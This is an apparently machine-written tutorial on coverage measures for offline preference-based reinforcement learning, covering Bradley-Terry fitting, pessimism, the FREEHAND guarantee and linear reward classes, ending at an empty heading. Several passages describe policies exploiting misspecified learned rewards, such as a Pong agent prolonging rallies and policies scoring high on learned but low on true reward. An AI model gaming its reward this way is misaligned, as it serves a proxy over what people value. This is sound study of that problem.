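# Coverage measures for general reward classes in offline preference-based reinforcement learning

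## Learning a policy from a fixed set of comparisons

Offline preference-based reinforcement learning trains a decision-making system from a fixed collection of human comparisons. People look at pairs of outputs, such as two answers to the same question or two clips of a simulated robot, and mark the one they prefer. A learning algorithm uses these marks to choose a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible output in each situation. The method suits tasks where people can recognize good behaviour more easily than they can write a formula for it. Chatbot developers rely heavily on such comparisons.

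How far the resulting policy can be trusted depends on which outputs people compared. Coverage is how well those outputs match the outputs of the policy the learner is meant to find. No single measure of coverage suits every problem, because what a comparison implies about other outputs depends on the kinds of scoring rule the learner can choose from.

### Comparisons and the Bradley-Terry model

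In the simplest version of the problem, the policy receives a prompt and produces a response in one step. The response has a reward, a number representing how much people value it. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) treats language-model training this way, with the whole response as a single action. Longer problems have H steps. At each step the policy observes a state and takes an action, and the full sequence of states and actions is a trajectory. Theorists usually define a trajectory's reward as the sum of its steps' rewards. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) allows any reward that depends on the trajectory as a whole, because common measures of text quality apply to a finished text.

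The learner never observes the true reward, r*. Each record in its dataset holds two responses (or two trajectories) and a label for the preferred one. The responses are drawn from a distribution μ, called the comparison data. If the two sides come from different sources, their distributions are μ0 and μ1. The dataset uses comparisons instead of scores because people find it much easier to give consistent comparisons. Christiano, Leike and colleagues found this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), where they trained Atari players and simulated robots using clips one or two seconds long.

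Getting from labels back to rewards takes a model of the person doing the labelling. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(first preferred) = σ(r(first) − r(second)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A response whose reward is one point higher wins about 73% of the time, and a two-point lead raises that to 88%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. The formula implies that people make almost no mistakes when the reward gap is large, but real people keep making them at some steady rate, so the same researchers assumed that a tenth of the answers were random.

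### Fitting a reward

Maximum-likelihood fitting chooses the candidate reward function r under which the Bradley-Terry model assigns the highest probability to the labels people gave. This is equivalent to minimizing the sum of −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) over all comparisons.

Suppose 100 people compare responses A and B, and 88 of them choose A. The likelihood is highest when σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 0.88, which means r(A) − r(B) = ln(88/12), or about 2. Rewards of 102 and 100 fit these labels as well as 2 and 0 do, because adding a constant to every reward leaves the differences, and therefore the predictions, unchanged. If people only compare responses to the same prompt, the constant can differ between prompts without changing the fit. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that no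 amount of preference data can separate two reward functions that induce the same preferences.

Whether such an ambiguity does harm depends on how the reward is used. A constant shared by all responses to a prompt does not affect the choice among them, because it shifts their rewards equally. It can do harm in tasks of variable length, and *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) gives the example of a task that ends on success or failure. A constant added to the reward of every step cancels when people compare clips of equal length, but it can change which policy is best, because a policy that prolongs the task receives the constant more often.

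Comparisons can therefore reveal only differences in reward. Under the Bradley-Terry model, they reveal the size of a difference as well as its sign, but this depends on people being inconsistent. If all 100 people had chosen A, the labels would show that A is better but put no upper limit on how much better. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that noisy comparisons of the Bradley-Terry kind carry information about magnitudes, while noiseless ones carry only an order. Magnitudes matter when outcomes involve chance, since a learner may have to weigh a dependable, middling result against a gamble between a good one and a bad one.

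The comparisons can also leave a gap between groups of responses. For a single prompt, they form a graph in which each response is a node and an edge joins any two responses that have been compared. Zhu and colleagues note that when this graph is connected, the comparisons determine every reward up to a shared additive constant. When the graph has two separate components, the learner can raise or lower all the rewards in one component relative to the other without changing the fit. A response that has not been compared with any other is a component by itself.

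### What "offline" rules out

In the offline setting, the learner cannot ask someone to compare the isolated response with another. In the standard version, as *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) describes it, the learner has a static set of reward-free trajectories, preference labels on some pairs of segments from them, and no further contact with the environment. Good reasons to accept this restriction include the cost and delay of human feedback, which Zhan and colleagues cite, and the need to avoid having a half-trained system experiment on patients or students, which Jiang and Xie (2025) raise in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*.

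A fixed set of comparisons is a problem because training changes what the policy produces. The labels cover one set of responses, but a policy trained to maximise the fitted reward moves towards another. Christiano and colleagues normally kept collecting comparisons as their agent improved. When they used only comparisons from the beginning of training, the agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies. The agent could still play games without limit, so the experiment isolates the effect of freezing the comparisons.

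This can happen even with perfect labels and a perfect fit. Suppose the prompt is "What is the capital of Australia?" Response A gives Canberra, in 21 words, and response B is the single word "Sydney". Again 88 of 100 people prefer A. The true reward is 2 points for a correct answer and nothing for length, while a rival reward function gives 0.1 points per word and ignores correctness. Both place A exactly 2 points above B, so they assign the same probability to every label. Response C is a 41-word paragraph explaining that the capital is Sydney. Its true reward is 0, but the rival function gives it 4.1 points, the highest score of the three. A policy that maximizes the rival reward will always answer with C. More labels on A and B would not reveal the mistake, and neither would a test on held-out comparisons of A and B.

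Trained reward models behave similarly. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) reports on 25 reward models that reached nearly the same accuracy on responses like those in their training data but diverged on other responses. Policies trained with these models became closely tuned to the particular model that guided them. This is fairly direct evidence that the labels did not determine the reward, though disagreement alone does not reveal which models were wrong. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) reports cases with a known true reward, in which policies left the training distribution and earned high learned rewards but did poorly on the true ones. The researchers chose three tasks where preference learning often goes wrong, so the results show how the failure can happen, not how often it does. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical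 treatment of deep learning, calls the difference between a reward model's accuracy on the training distribution and its accuracy on the optimized policy's responses the "reward-model generalization gap".

### Realizability, confidence sets and pessimism

Any guarantee is relative to a target policy, π, whose value the learned policy should approach. A policy's value is its average true reward. The target need not be the best policy. If the dataset contains nothing relevant to the best policy, a guarantee of doing nearly as well as some decent, well-covered policy is still useful.

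The learner also needs a set of reward functions to consider, called the reward class G. It might contain every weighted sum of ten measured features, or every function that a given neural network can compute. Realizability is the assumption that r* belongs to G. In the Australian case, a class containing only the per-word reward violates realizability, and a learner restricted to it will choose C because the class contains no alternative. A class containing only the correctness reward satisfies realizability but leaves nothing to learn from the labels. If the class contains both functions, realizability holds, but the labels do not distinguish between them. Enlarging the class makes realizability more plausible but also adds more incorrect reward functions that the comparisons cannot rule out.

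A learner can maintain a confidence set of the reward functions in G that fit the comparisons almost as well as the best one. Zhan and colleagues include each function whose log-likelihood is within a chosen margin of the maximum. If the class is realizable and the margin is suitable, the set contains r* with high probability.

A pessimistic learner rates each policy by the reward function in the confidence set that is least favourable to it, then chooses the policy with the highest rating. Comparisons don't determine the overall level of reward, so Zhan and colleagues first subtract the average reward of a reference distribution, such as the responses in the data. Suppose the reference is response B. A beats B by 2 points under both candidate rewards, so its pessimistic rating is 2. C beats B by 4 points under the per-word reward but by 0 under the correctness reward, so its pessimistic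 rating is 0. The learner therefore picks A without needing to determine which candidate reward is true.

A pessimistic learner passes over good responses when it lacks evidence that they are good. For example, a response D consisting of the single word "Canberra" has a true reward of 2, the same as A's, but the per-word reward rates it level with B, so its pessimistic rating is 0. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the usual advice in online learning is the opposite, that an algorithm should overrate what it knows little about so that it collects the missing data. Offline, the algorithm gets no new data to correct an overestimate.

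Pessimism also guards against bad luck in sampling. Jiang and Xie illustrate this with a choice among three options with noisy rewards, one of which looks best only because it has a few lucky samples. A learner that trusts the averages picks that option, while one that ranks options by the bottom of their confidence intervals picks a well-sampled one. The second learner's loss is at most the uncertainty about the best option. More samples would fix this kind of error, but not the one in the Australian example, which comes from which responses people compared rather than how often they compared them. Zhu and colleagues prove that, without pessimism, a policy built on the best-fitting reward can fail at every sample size.

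### How much must the data contain?

Pessimism gives a useful guarantee only if no function in the confidence set rates the target policy far too low. Otherwise, the learner may choose a much worse policy. The data therefore have to cover the target policy in some sense, and there are two extreme views of what that requires.

The strict view requires every response that the target policy uses to appear reasonably often in the data. The usual measure is the density ratio, the target policy's probability of a response divided by its probability in the data. If the target gives a response half the time and the response makes up 1% of the data, the ratio is 50. If the response is absent from the data, the ratio is infinite. In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) use a per-step version of this condition for simplicity, but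 note that theorists can relax it by testing the ratio only against functions in the relevant class. The strict view requires no assumptions about how rewards behave, but it does require a great deal of data. Twenty steps with two possible actions each allow more than a million action sequences, and a language model will rarely produce a long answer that matches one in its dataset word for word.

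The lenient view defines coverage in terms of features, which are measured properties of a response such as its length or number of factual errors. It requires only that the data vary along the features on which the target policy differs from the reference. If reward is a weighted sum of known features, each comparison is evidence about the weights, and the weights apply to every response, including unseen ones. Jiang and Xie point out that this kind of coverage can hold even when the density ratio is infinite. The Australian dataset lacks it because its two responses differ in both correctness and length, so the learner cannot tell which property people were rewarding.

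The two views differ in what they assume about rewards, and the comparisons alone cannot settle that difference. Zhan and colleagues account for both views with a single coverage coefficient that depends on the reward class.

### Four responses to one prompt

Suppose a customer asks a shop whether a late parcel qualifies for a refund. There are four possible replies, each either accurate or inaccurate and either polite or impolite.

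| Reply | (accurate, polite) | Share of the data | Share under the target policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong and curt | (0,0) | 1/3 | 0 |
| Right and curt | (1,0) | 1/3 | 0 |
| Wrong and courteous | (0,1) | 1/3 | 0 |
| Right and courteous | (1,1) | 0 | 1 |

Both replies in each comparison come independently from the data distribution, so people compare the first three replies with one another and never see the fourth, which is the one the target policy always gives.

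With enough labels, the learner can measure how much people prefer (1,0) and (0,1) to (0,0). On the strict view of coverage, it still knows nothing about (1,1), whose density ratio is infinite. On the lenient view, the learner should do well, because the data contain accurate and inaccurate replies as well as polite and impolite ones. If accuracy and politeness each add a fixed amount to the reward, the learner can add the two amounts to find how much people prefer (1,1) to (0,0). But customers may enjoy courtesy only when the answer is right, or find an accurate reply more credible when it is blunt. Such rewards can agree with every comparison among the first three replies and still disagree about the fourth. What must a learner assume about rewards for comparisons among three replies to determine the value of the fourth?

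## How coverage is measured relative to a reward class

A wrong candidate reward does little harm if the comparison data can rule it out. The harmful candidates nearly match the true reward on the compared pairs but give the target policy the wrong value. Zhan and colleagues therefore measure coverage by the worst such candidate in the reward class, so the same dataset can cover a policy well for one class and not at all for another.

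### The class-relative coverage coefficient

For a candidate r, the reward error is g = r* − r. Where g is positive, the candidate rates a response too low. Zhan and colleagues define the coverage coefficient as

C = max{0, sup over r in G of E[g(τ0) − g(τ1)] / sqrt(E_data[(g(τ0) − g(τ1))²])}.

The numerator is how much the candidate reward underrates the target policy π relative to the reference distribution ν, with τ0 drawn from π and τ1 from ν. The denominator is the candidate's root-mean-square error on the reward gap between two compared responses, with τ0 drawn from μ0 and τ1 from μ1. "Sup" means the largest value of the ratio, or the limit the values approach if no candidate attains it. The true reward has no error, and its ratio is set to zero.

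In the refund example, suppose the true reward is one point for accuracy plus one for politeness, and the reference distribution is the data. The table gives the errors of four wrong candidates.

| Candidate reward | Error on (0,0), (1,0), (0,1), (1,1) | Error on the target | Error on the data | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only accuracy counts | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Nothing counts | 0, 1, 1, 2 | 4/3 | 2/3 | 2 |
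| Both traits count double | 0, −1, −1, −2 | −4/3 | 2/3 | −2 |
| Each trait counts, but together they earn nothing | 0, 0, 0, 2 | 2 | 0 | infinite |

The candidate that rewards only accuracy underrates every polite reply by one point. The target policy always sends a polite reply, and a third of the replies in the data are polite, so the numerator is 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. Two independent draws from the data differ in politeness with probability 2 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, so the root-mean-square error is √(4/9), which is also 2/3.

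A class containing the true reward and the accuracy-only reward has C = 1. Adding the reward that gives neither trait any weight raises C to 2. Adding the reward that doubles the weight on both traits leaves C unchanged, because that reward overrates the target policy and a pessimistic learner rates each policy by the least favourable candidate. Adding the last candidate makes C infinite, because it matches the true reward on every comparison among the first three replies but undervalues the fourth by two points.

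### FREEHAND and its guarantee

Zhan and colleagues pair this coefficient with an algorithm called FREEHAND, a loose acronym for offline reinforcement learning with human feedback. It builds the confidence set described earlier, with a chosen margin on the log-likelihood, and computes the policy that maximizes

min over r in the confidence set of (E_π[r] − E_ν[r]).

The analysis assumes that realizability holds, that all rewards lie between 0 and R, and that the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model or a similar increasing curve. For multi-step tasks, it also assumes that the learner knows how the environment responds to actions, at least at first.

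The proof starts by showing that r* is in the confidence set. Suppose G is finite, and let r be any candidate in it. For each comparison, consider the probability r gives to the observed label divided by the probability r* gives to it. Since the labels follow r*, the expected value of this ratio is the sum over both labels of P_r*(label) × P_r(label)/P_r*(label), which is the sum of P_r(label), or 1. The comparisons are independent, so the product of all N ratios also has an expected value of 1. By Markov's inequality, this product exceeds |G|/δ with probability at most δ/|G|. Summing over all candidates in G, with probability at least 1 − δ, no candidate's log-likelihood exceeds that of r* by more than log(|G|/δ).

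A margin of that size therefore keeps r* in the set. For 1,000 candidates and a 5% risk of failure, the margin is log(20,000), or about 9.9, regardless of the number of comparisons. If the data can detect that a candidate is wrong, its shortfall grows in proportion to N, so it eventually drops out of the set. For infinite classes, Zhan and colleagues use brackets, which are pairs of functions that bound the candidates' label probabilities from below and above to within 1/N. The number of brackets needed, N_G, replaces the number of candidates.

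The next step shows that every function left in the set has a small error on the compared pairs. By a standard result on maximum likelihood, a candidate that fits nearly as well as r* must predict nearly the same label probabilities. The mean squared difference between the two sets of predictions is at most a constant times log(N_G/δ)/N. Turning this into a statement about rewards requires the slope of the curve σ, because where the curve is flat, very different reward gaps produce almost the same probability. Let κ be 1 divided by the smallest slope of σ between −R and R. A difference of p in probability then corresponds to a difference of at most κp in the reward gap. Every r in the confidence set therefore satisfies

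sqrt(E_data[(g(τ0) − g(τ1))²]) ≤ ε_N, where ε_N = κ · sqrt(c · log(N_G/δ)/N)

and c is a fixed constant.

It remains to bound the loss of the learned policy, π̂. Write V(π, r) = E_π[r] − E_ν[r], and let L(π) be the smallest value of V(π, r) over the confidence set. Let r_π be the candidate that attains this minimum for the target policy. Because r* is in the set, V(π̂, r*) ≥ L(π̂). Because π̂ maximizes L, L(π̂) ≥ L(π) = V(π, r_π). Together these give

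E_π[r*] − E_π̂[r*] = V(π, r*) − V(π̂, r*) ≤ V(π, r*) − V(π, r_π).

The right-hand side is the error of a single candidate, r_π, on the target policy. By the definition of C, it is at most C times that candidate's error on the data, which gives

shortfall from the target policy ≤ C · κ · sqrt(c · log(N_G/δ)/N).

The responses that the learned policy π̂ produces do not appear on the right-hand side. The bound holds even if π̂ produces responses that nobody compared, because the policy's pessimistic rating cannot exceed its true value relative to the reference.

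### The factors in the bound

Halving the shortfall takes four times as many comparisons, and so does keeping it the same when C doubles. The size of the reward class matters less. At a 5% risk of failure (δ = 0.05), going from a thousand candidate rewards to a million raises log(N_G/δ) from about 9.9 to 16.8, which raises the bound by about 30%. For rewards that are linear in d features, log N_G is roughly proportional to d.

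The factor κ can be far larger. The slope of σ at x is σ(x)(1 − σ(x)) = 1/(2 + e^x + e^(−x)), which is smallest at the ends of the range, so

κ = 2 + e^R + e^(−R).

κ is about 5 for R = 1 and about 150 for R = 5. Since the number of comparisons needed grows with κ², the wider range requires roughly 870 times as many. This is because people's choices hardly change once the reward gap is large. Increasing the gap from five points to six raises the better response's win rate from 99.3% to 99.8%, whereas increasing it from zero to one raises the win rate from 50% to 73%.

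These figures describe the worst case. The proof applies the smallest slope to every comparison, though a real dataset may consist mostly of pairs with small reward gaps. If all the candidates in the confidence set gave every compared pair a gap below one point, the relevant factor would be about 5, even if some other pair of responses were five points apart. κ is much larger for long tasks. If each of 20 steps can add a point, R is 20 and κ is about 485 million. The constant c is also unspecified, so the bound shows how the amount of data needed scales but can't be used to calculate the number of comparisons.

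When the learner must also estimate how the environment responds to actions, Zhan and colleagues build a second confidence set, for the transition probabilities, and take the minimum over both sets. The bound gains a term for errors in predicting the next state. This term has its own coverage coefficient and grows with the number of steps and the reward range. It is absent in the one-step setting, where a response ends the task.

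### A chi-squared divergence restricted to the class

The definition of C simplifies when both sides of each pair come independently from the same distribution μ and μ is also the reference. For two independent draws X and Y from one distribution, E[(X − Y)²] = 2 Var(X). The denominator of C is therefore sqrt(2 Var_μ g), and

C² = ½ · sup over g of (E_π g − E_μ g)² / Var_μ g.

Strictly, the supremum covers only errors that underrate the target policy. If every error can occur with either sign, this restriction makes no difference.

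The expression closely resembles the chi-squared divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. With w for the density ratio π/μ, the divergence is

χ²(π‖μ) = E_μ[(w − 1)²].

It also has a variational formula, meaning that it equals the largest value of some expression over a set of test functions. The expression is the same one, (E_π g − E_μ g)² / Var_μ g, but g ranges over every function with finite variance. To see why, rewrite the difference in averages as

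E_π g − E_μ g = E_μ[(w − 1)(g − E_μ g)].

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, its square is at most χ²(π‖μ) · Var_μ g, with equality when g is the density ratio itself. C² is thus half the chi-squared divergence with its test functions limited to the errors that the reward class allows. Writing χ²_G for this restricted chi-squared divergence,

C² = ½ χ²_G(π‖μ).

The density ratio reflects every difference between the target policy and the data, but only differences related to a possible reward error contribute to C. If the target policy uses twice as many exclamation marks as the data, but no reward error in the class depends on exclamation marks, the difference does not contribute to C.

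Suppose the shop adds right-and-courteous replies to its data, so that they make up 10% and the other three kinds 30% each. The density ratio is 10 for right-and-courteous replies and 0 for the rest, so the full chi-squared divergence is 0.1 × 81 + 0.9 × 1 = 9. Now restrict the reward class to the true reward, the accuracy-only reward and the zero reward. The zero reward has the worst error, which averages 0.8 on the data, with a variance of 0.36, and equals 2 on the target. The restricted divergence is therefore 1.2²/0.36 = 4, which gives C of about 1.4, compared with about 2.1 for a class containing every function. With the original data, which lack right-and-courteous replies, the restricted divergence rises only to 8 (so C = 2, as in the table), while the full divergence is infinite.

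If the two sides come independently from different distributions, the squared denominator is Var_μ0 g + Var_μ1 g + (E_μ0 g − E_μ1 g)². The last term adds information when, for example, one side comes from a much weaker model than the other. If the two sides depend on each other, neither formula holds, and the mean square must be taken over the actual pairs. Such dependence is common in practice. For some of its language-model datasets, *Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) samples five or ten responses to each prompt and pairs the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring.

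#### Comparisons within a prompt

People usually compare two responses to the same prompt. If the prompt x comes from a fixed distribution and both responses come independently from μ given x, then

C² = ½ · sup over g of (E_x[E_π(g | x) − E_μ(g | x)])² / E_x[Var_μ(g | x)].

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) prove in *Pointwise or Pairwise* that the mean squared error on same-prompt reward differences is twice the average within-prompt variance of the error, which is the identity behind the denominator. They study learners that have numerical scores and must choose between fitting each score and fitting the differences between scores.

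Any part of the error that depends only on the prompt cancels from both halves of the formula. The reward class therefore needs to contain r* only up to a separate constant for each prompt. Lee and colleagues adopt this weaker form of realizability. The cancellation also means that variation between prompts provides no coverage. Suppose a candidate is one point too low on nearly every response to one prompt and one point too high on nearly every response to another. The variance of its error is about 1 over the pooled data, but the average variance within a prompt is close to zero. Using the pooled variance would greatly overestimate how much can be learned from the comparisons.

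### How the coefficient responds to the class and the reference

Adding candidates to G can raise C but never lower it. A developer who enlarges the class to make realizability more plausible may therefore weaken the guarantee by increasing both C and log N_G.

When the target policy equals the reference distribution, the numerator is zero for every candidate, so C is also zero. FREEHAND's policy is then at least as good as the reference whenever r* is in the confidence set, even with few comparisons. Zhan and colleagues note that this property is specific to preference feedback, where the learner must subtract a reference. They recommend using one side of the data, such as μ1, as the reference, so that the learned policy does at least as well as the responses on that side.

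A badly chosen reference can worsen the coverage of other policies. Suppose the shop's reference is the policy that always sends the fourth reply, which is missing from the original data. That policy has C = 0. But because the data include no comparisons with the fourth reply, the class may contain a reward that fits all the comparisons and rates that reply too high. In that case the right-and-curt reply can have an infinite coefficient, even though it makes up a third of the data. Rashidinejad and Tian suggest the distribution of preferred responses as a baseline for their own method.

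C also depends on which member of the class is the true reward, which the learner does not know. Suppose the class consists of the two-trait reward, the accuracy-only reward and the reward under which nothing counts. On the original data, C is 2 if the two-trait reward is true and 1 if only accuracy counts. It is 0 if nothing counts, because both other candidates then overrate the target policy. Taking the supremum over all pairs of functions in G, with their difference in place of g, removes this dependence. For this class, the result is 2 whichever reward is true. Under realizability, the all-pairs version is at least as large as C, so the guarantee still holds with it in place of C, though the guarantee may be looser than necessary.

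Multiplying g by any positive number leaves the ratio unchanged, because the numerator and denominator scale together. Suppose a class limits the size of each reward weight, and the true weights lie well inside the limit. Halving the limit removes some candidates with large errors but keeps smaller errors in the same directions, which have the same ratios, so C does not change. The tighter limit can still help by reducing κ and N_G. A tighter limit lowers C only if it removes every error in some direction, as can happen when the true reward lies on the boundary of the class.

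### The error modulus

Because C does not depend on scale, it can be too strict. Suppose the shop is almost certain that the effects of accuracy and politeness add up, but allows for an extra effect of at most 0.01 points in either direction when a reply has both. Some candidate then fits all the comparisons among the first three replies perfectly and undervalues the fourth by 0.01. Its ratio is 0.01/0, so C is infinite, even though the shop can lose at most 0.01 points from this effect.

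The error modulus keeps track of the size of the errors:

ω(ε) = sup{E[g(τ0) − g(τ1)] : r in G, root-mean-square error on the data ≤ ε}.

The expectation is the numerator of C, with τ0 from the target policy and τ1 from the reference. FREEHAND's proof uses C only in its last inequality. The candidate r_π has a data error of at most ε_N, so by definition its error on the target policy is at most ω(ε_N). The guarantee becomes

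shortfall from the target policy ≤ ω(ε_N).

This is never worse than the earlier bound, because ω(ε) ≤ Cε whenever C is finite.

In one example class, the candidate errors are t × (accuracy + politeness) + b × (accuracy × politeness), with t between 0 and 1 and b between −0.01 and 0.01. The data error is 2t/3, since b affects only the reply that nobody compared. The target error is 4t/3 + b, so ω(ε) = 2ε + 0.01 for ε up to 2/3. With a data error of 0.1, the bound is 0.21 points, and it falls towards 0.01 with more comparisons. It never reaches zero because no number of comparisons among the first three replies can measure b. Halving the limit on b would halve this floor but leave C infinite.

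The coefficient C and the modulus ω are closely related in many classes. If G contains every weighted average of r and r* whenever it contains r, then the error of any reward in G can be scaled down towards zero while the reward stays in G. The ratio ω(ε)/ε therefore never decreases as ε falls, and its limit is C. This makes C the slope of the modulus near zero, where the data are almost perfect. In the example, the ratio is 2.1 at ε = 0.1 and 12 at ε = 0.001, and it grows without bound as ε approaches zero.

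Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024), in *On Sample-Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning*, make a similar allowance in a measure they call data diversity. They study learners that observe rewards, so they subtract no reference. For a chosen slack s, their coefficient is the smallest number D for which

(E_π g)² ≤ D · E_μ[g²] + s

holds for every difference g between two functions in the class. With s = 0 this is an ordinary ratio, and it is infinite if some g vanishes on the data but has a non-zero average on the target. A little slack can make it finite. Putting the shop's target and data errors into the same inequality, a slack of 0.0002 brings the coefficient down from infinity to 8. Nguyen-Tang and Arora let the slack shrink as the dataset grows, in proportion to 1/√K for K recorded episodes.

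### Which algorithms need which coefficient

FREEHAND requires only the average value of one policy under one candidate at a time, so errors of opposite sign on different responses can cancel. A learner that must be accurate on each response needs a stronger condition. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) treats alignment as recovering a whole target distribution over responses, and one of its methods does this by maximum likelihood alone. Its coverage coefficient compares E_π[g²] with E_μ[g²], after subtracting g's average over the data for each prompt.

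The difference between average and squared error matters when the target policy mixes responses, because errors of opposite sign can cancel in the average. Suppose the policy sends the right-and-curt reply half the time and the wrong-and-courteous reply the other half, and a candidate's rating is one point too low for the first reply and one point too high for the second. The candidate's average error on the target is zero, so it adds nothing to C. Its squared error is 1 on the target and 2/3 on the original data, a ratio of 1.5. When the target is a single response, as in the earlier examples, no errors can cancel, and the squared-error ratio is exactly χ²_G, or 2C².

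Zhan and colleagues compare squared errors directly when people judge single actions instead of whole trajectories. Here, a preference depends on the reward an action would bring if the policy acted optimally afterwards. The learner fits each action's advantage, its value relative to the best action in the same state, and picks the top-rated action without pessimism. On the target side of the coefficient, the state and one action come from the optimal policy, and the other action is drawn uniformly from all available actions. To guarantee a finite coefficient for any class, the data must cover the optimal policy's states and actions, and one side of the comparisons must include every action. Whoever collects the data can meet the second requirement by choosing which actions to show.

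This guarantee also assumes that near-ties for the best action are rare (a margin condition). If the best action is always better than the others by a fixed gap, the number of comparisons needed for a shortfall of ε grows like 1/ε, compared with 1/ε² for FREEHAND. The steepness factor κ depends on the range of advantages instead of the range of total reward. In a 20-step task where no single action lowers the total reward by more than one point, κ would be about 5 instead of 485 million.

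A greedy learner picks the response with the highest fitted reward, so it can choose badly if an error ranks a poor response first. Lee and colleagues therefore define a coefficient, A, that covers every policy that is greedy for some reward function in the class. For each prompt, they list the responses that some reward function in the class ranks first, take the one that is rarest in the data, and compute 1 divided by its probability. A is the average of this value over prompts. If the centred prediction error is at most γ, the greedy policy's shortfall is at most 2·sqrt(A − 1)·γ. The same bound holds for a pessimistic policy with A replaced by S, the average of 1 divided by the probability of the optimal response.

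Suppose there is one prompt, the optimal response makes up half the data, and some function in the class gives its highest score to a response that makes up 1%. Then the factor sqrt(S − 1) is 1, and sqrt(A − 1) is almost 10. For a policy that gives one response per prompt, S − 1 is the full chi-squared divergence. Lee and colleagues thus use the class to limit which responses could rank first, but not which errors are possible on a given response. They credit Chen and Jiang (2019) with an earlier restriction of this kind. Their pessimistic rule also requires the learner to know γ and the data distribution to compute a penalty. FREEHAND needs neither, because the confidence set supplies the penalty, but its search over policies and rewards is computationally hard in general.

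Rashidinejad and Tian's method, POWER, avoids that search by replacing the confidence set with a penalty, which adds each candidate's misfit to the objective. Under some conditions, the problem reduces to a single minimization that suits language models. The guarantee holds for general reward classes, but its bound grows with C² + 1, while FREEHAND's grows with C. At C = 10, these factors are 101 and 10. Both bounds shrink like 1/√N, so the difference matters most for policies that the data cover poorly.

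Class-relative ratios first appeared in problems where the learner observes rewards. In these problems the learner often estimates long-run values, and the relevant error is the Bellman error, the mismatch between the estimated value at one step and the reward plus the estimated value at the next. According to Nguyen-Tang and Arora, Xie and colleagues (2021) used the ratio of the squared Bellman error on the target policy to that on the data. Song and colleagues (2022) used a coefficient close to data diversity with no slack. This coefficient averages the target error before squaring it, so it is never larger than Xie's ratio. Uehara and Sun (2021), who estimate a model of the environment, used a relative condition number, which compares how the target and data distributions vary along features.

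These coefficients apply to more than one form of pessimism. Nguyen-Tang and Arora prove comparable bounds, which shrink like 1/√K, for three forms, which use a confidence set, a penalty, or a value function drawn at random from a distribution tilted towards low values. Xie and colleagues had proved only the slower rate K^(−1/3) for the penalty.

Some measures are stricter because they consider each data point separately, so the worst-case pair of functions can differ from point to point. One is the D²-divergence of Di and colleagues (2023), which, as Nguyen-Tang and Arora describe it, measures how far an individual point lies from the dataset. Suppose 100 candidates each misjudge the target policy by one point on a different one of 100 equally likely prompts. Each candidate's average error is only 0.01, but every prompt has a candidate that is off by a full point.

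Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, use a pointwise measure of this type for learning from preferences online. It is the largest ratio, over pairs of preference models, of their disagreement on a new pair of responses to the size of their disagreement on past comparisons. The learning objective subtracts a penalty for the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from a starting policy. They also show that, with this penalty, an offline learner can use its fitted model greedily, given coverage of a single policy and about 1/ε comparisons.

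Greedy learning works here because the penalty limits how far any candidate's optimal policy can move from the starting policy. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and η is the inverse strength of the penalty, each such policy assigns every response a probability between e^(−η) and e^η times its probability under the starting policy. The upper limit rises from about 2.7 at η = 1 to about 148 at η = 5, so protection falls quickly as the penalty weakens.

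## Rewards that are linear in known features

Suppose the learner considers only weighted sums of d measured features. Each response or trajectory τ has a vector of feature values, φ(τ), and every candidate reward has the form

r(τ) = ⟨θ, φ(τ)⟩ = θ₁φ₁(τ) + ... + θ_dφ_d(τ).

The features are fixed during training, so the learner only has to find the weights θ. A feature can be a complicated function of the text, as long as the reward is a weighted sum of the features. The lenient view of coverage, in which the data need to cover directions in feature space instead of individual responses, is based on this class of rewards.

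### The linear coverage coefficient

If the true weights are θ*, a candidate with weights θ has reward error g(τ) = ⟨Δ, φ(τ)⟩, where Δ = θ* − θ. The numerator of the coverage coefficient C then depends only on average features. Let

u = E_π[φ] − E_ν[φ]

be the target policy's mean feature vector minus that of the reference distribution. The numerator is ⟨Δ, u⟩. The squared denominator is ΔᵀΣΔ, where

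Σ = E_data[(φ(τ0) − φ(τ1))(φ(τ0) − φ(τ1))ᵀ]

is the matrix of average squares and products of the feature differences between compared responses. If the compared pairs differ along every direction, Σ has an inverse, and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

⟨Δ, u⟩ = ⟨Σ^(1/2)Δ, Σ^(−1/2)u⟩ ≤ sqrt(ΔᵀΣΔ) · sqrt(uᵀΣ^(−1)u).

Dividing by the first factor on the right yields

C ≤ C_lin = sqrt(uᵀΣ^(−1)u).

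C_lin is the length of u after a rescaling that stretches the directions in which compared responses hardly differ. Zhan and colleagues use the same argument, with averages over the dataset instead of expectations, to show that their general guarantee recovers Zhu and colleagues' earlier linear guarantee up to logarithmic factors.

The two coefficients are equal whenever the class contains θ* − tΣ^(−1)u for some t > 0, because Cauchy-Schwarz holds with equality when Δ is a positive multiple of Σ^(−1)u. A class that limits only the length of θ contains such a candidate if θ* is strictly shorter than the limit. Other restrictions can make C smaller. Suppose the shop in the refund example rules out negative weights, and customers care about neither trait. Then no candidate underrates a reply with both traits, so C is 0.

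Σ has no inverse if there is a direction along which no compared pair differs. C is then infinite if u has a component in that direction and the class allows errors there that underrate the target. If u has no such component, the formula still works when restricted to the directions along which pairs do differ.

### The refund example

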